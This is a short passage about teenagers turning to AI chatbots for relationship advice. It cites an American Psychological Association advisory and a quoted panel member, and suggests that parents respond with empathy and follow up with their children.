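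The American Psychological Association has issued a health advisory on AI and adolescents, along with advice for parents. WCW's *Talking to AI* quotes Linda Charmaraman, a member of the advisory panel, who suggests that parents and teenagers ask together who is behind a piece of advice and whether it is relevant to "teens like me". She was talking about health information, but the questions also suit relationship advice, particularly when a chatbot sounds certain about what someone's silence means.

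Parents may help more by improving their own answers. Most American teenagers who ask a chatbot for personal advice also discuss the subject with a parent, so parents still have a chance to help if they take the problem seriously, which parents in the dating experiment tended not to do. A father whose son is miserable about a girl could start by agreeing that it hurts, then ask what she might say about it. He also knows his son and can ask a week later how things went.
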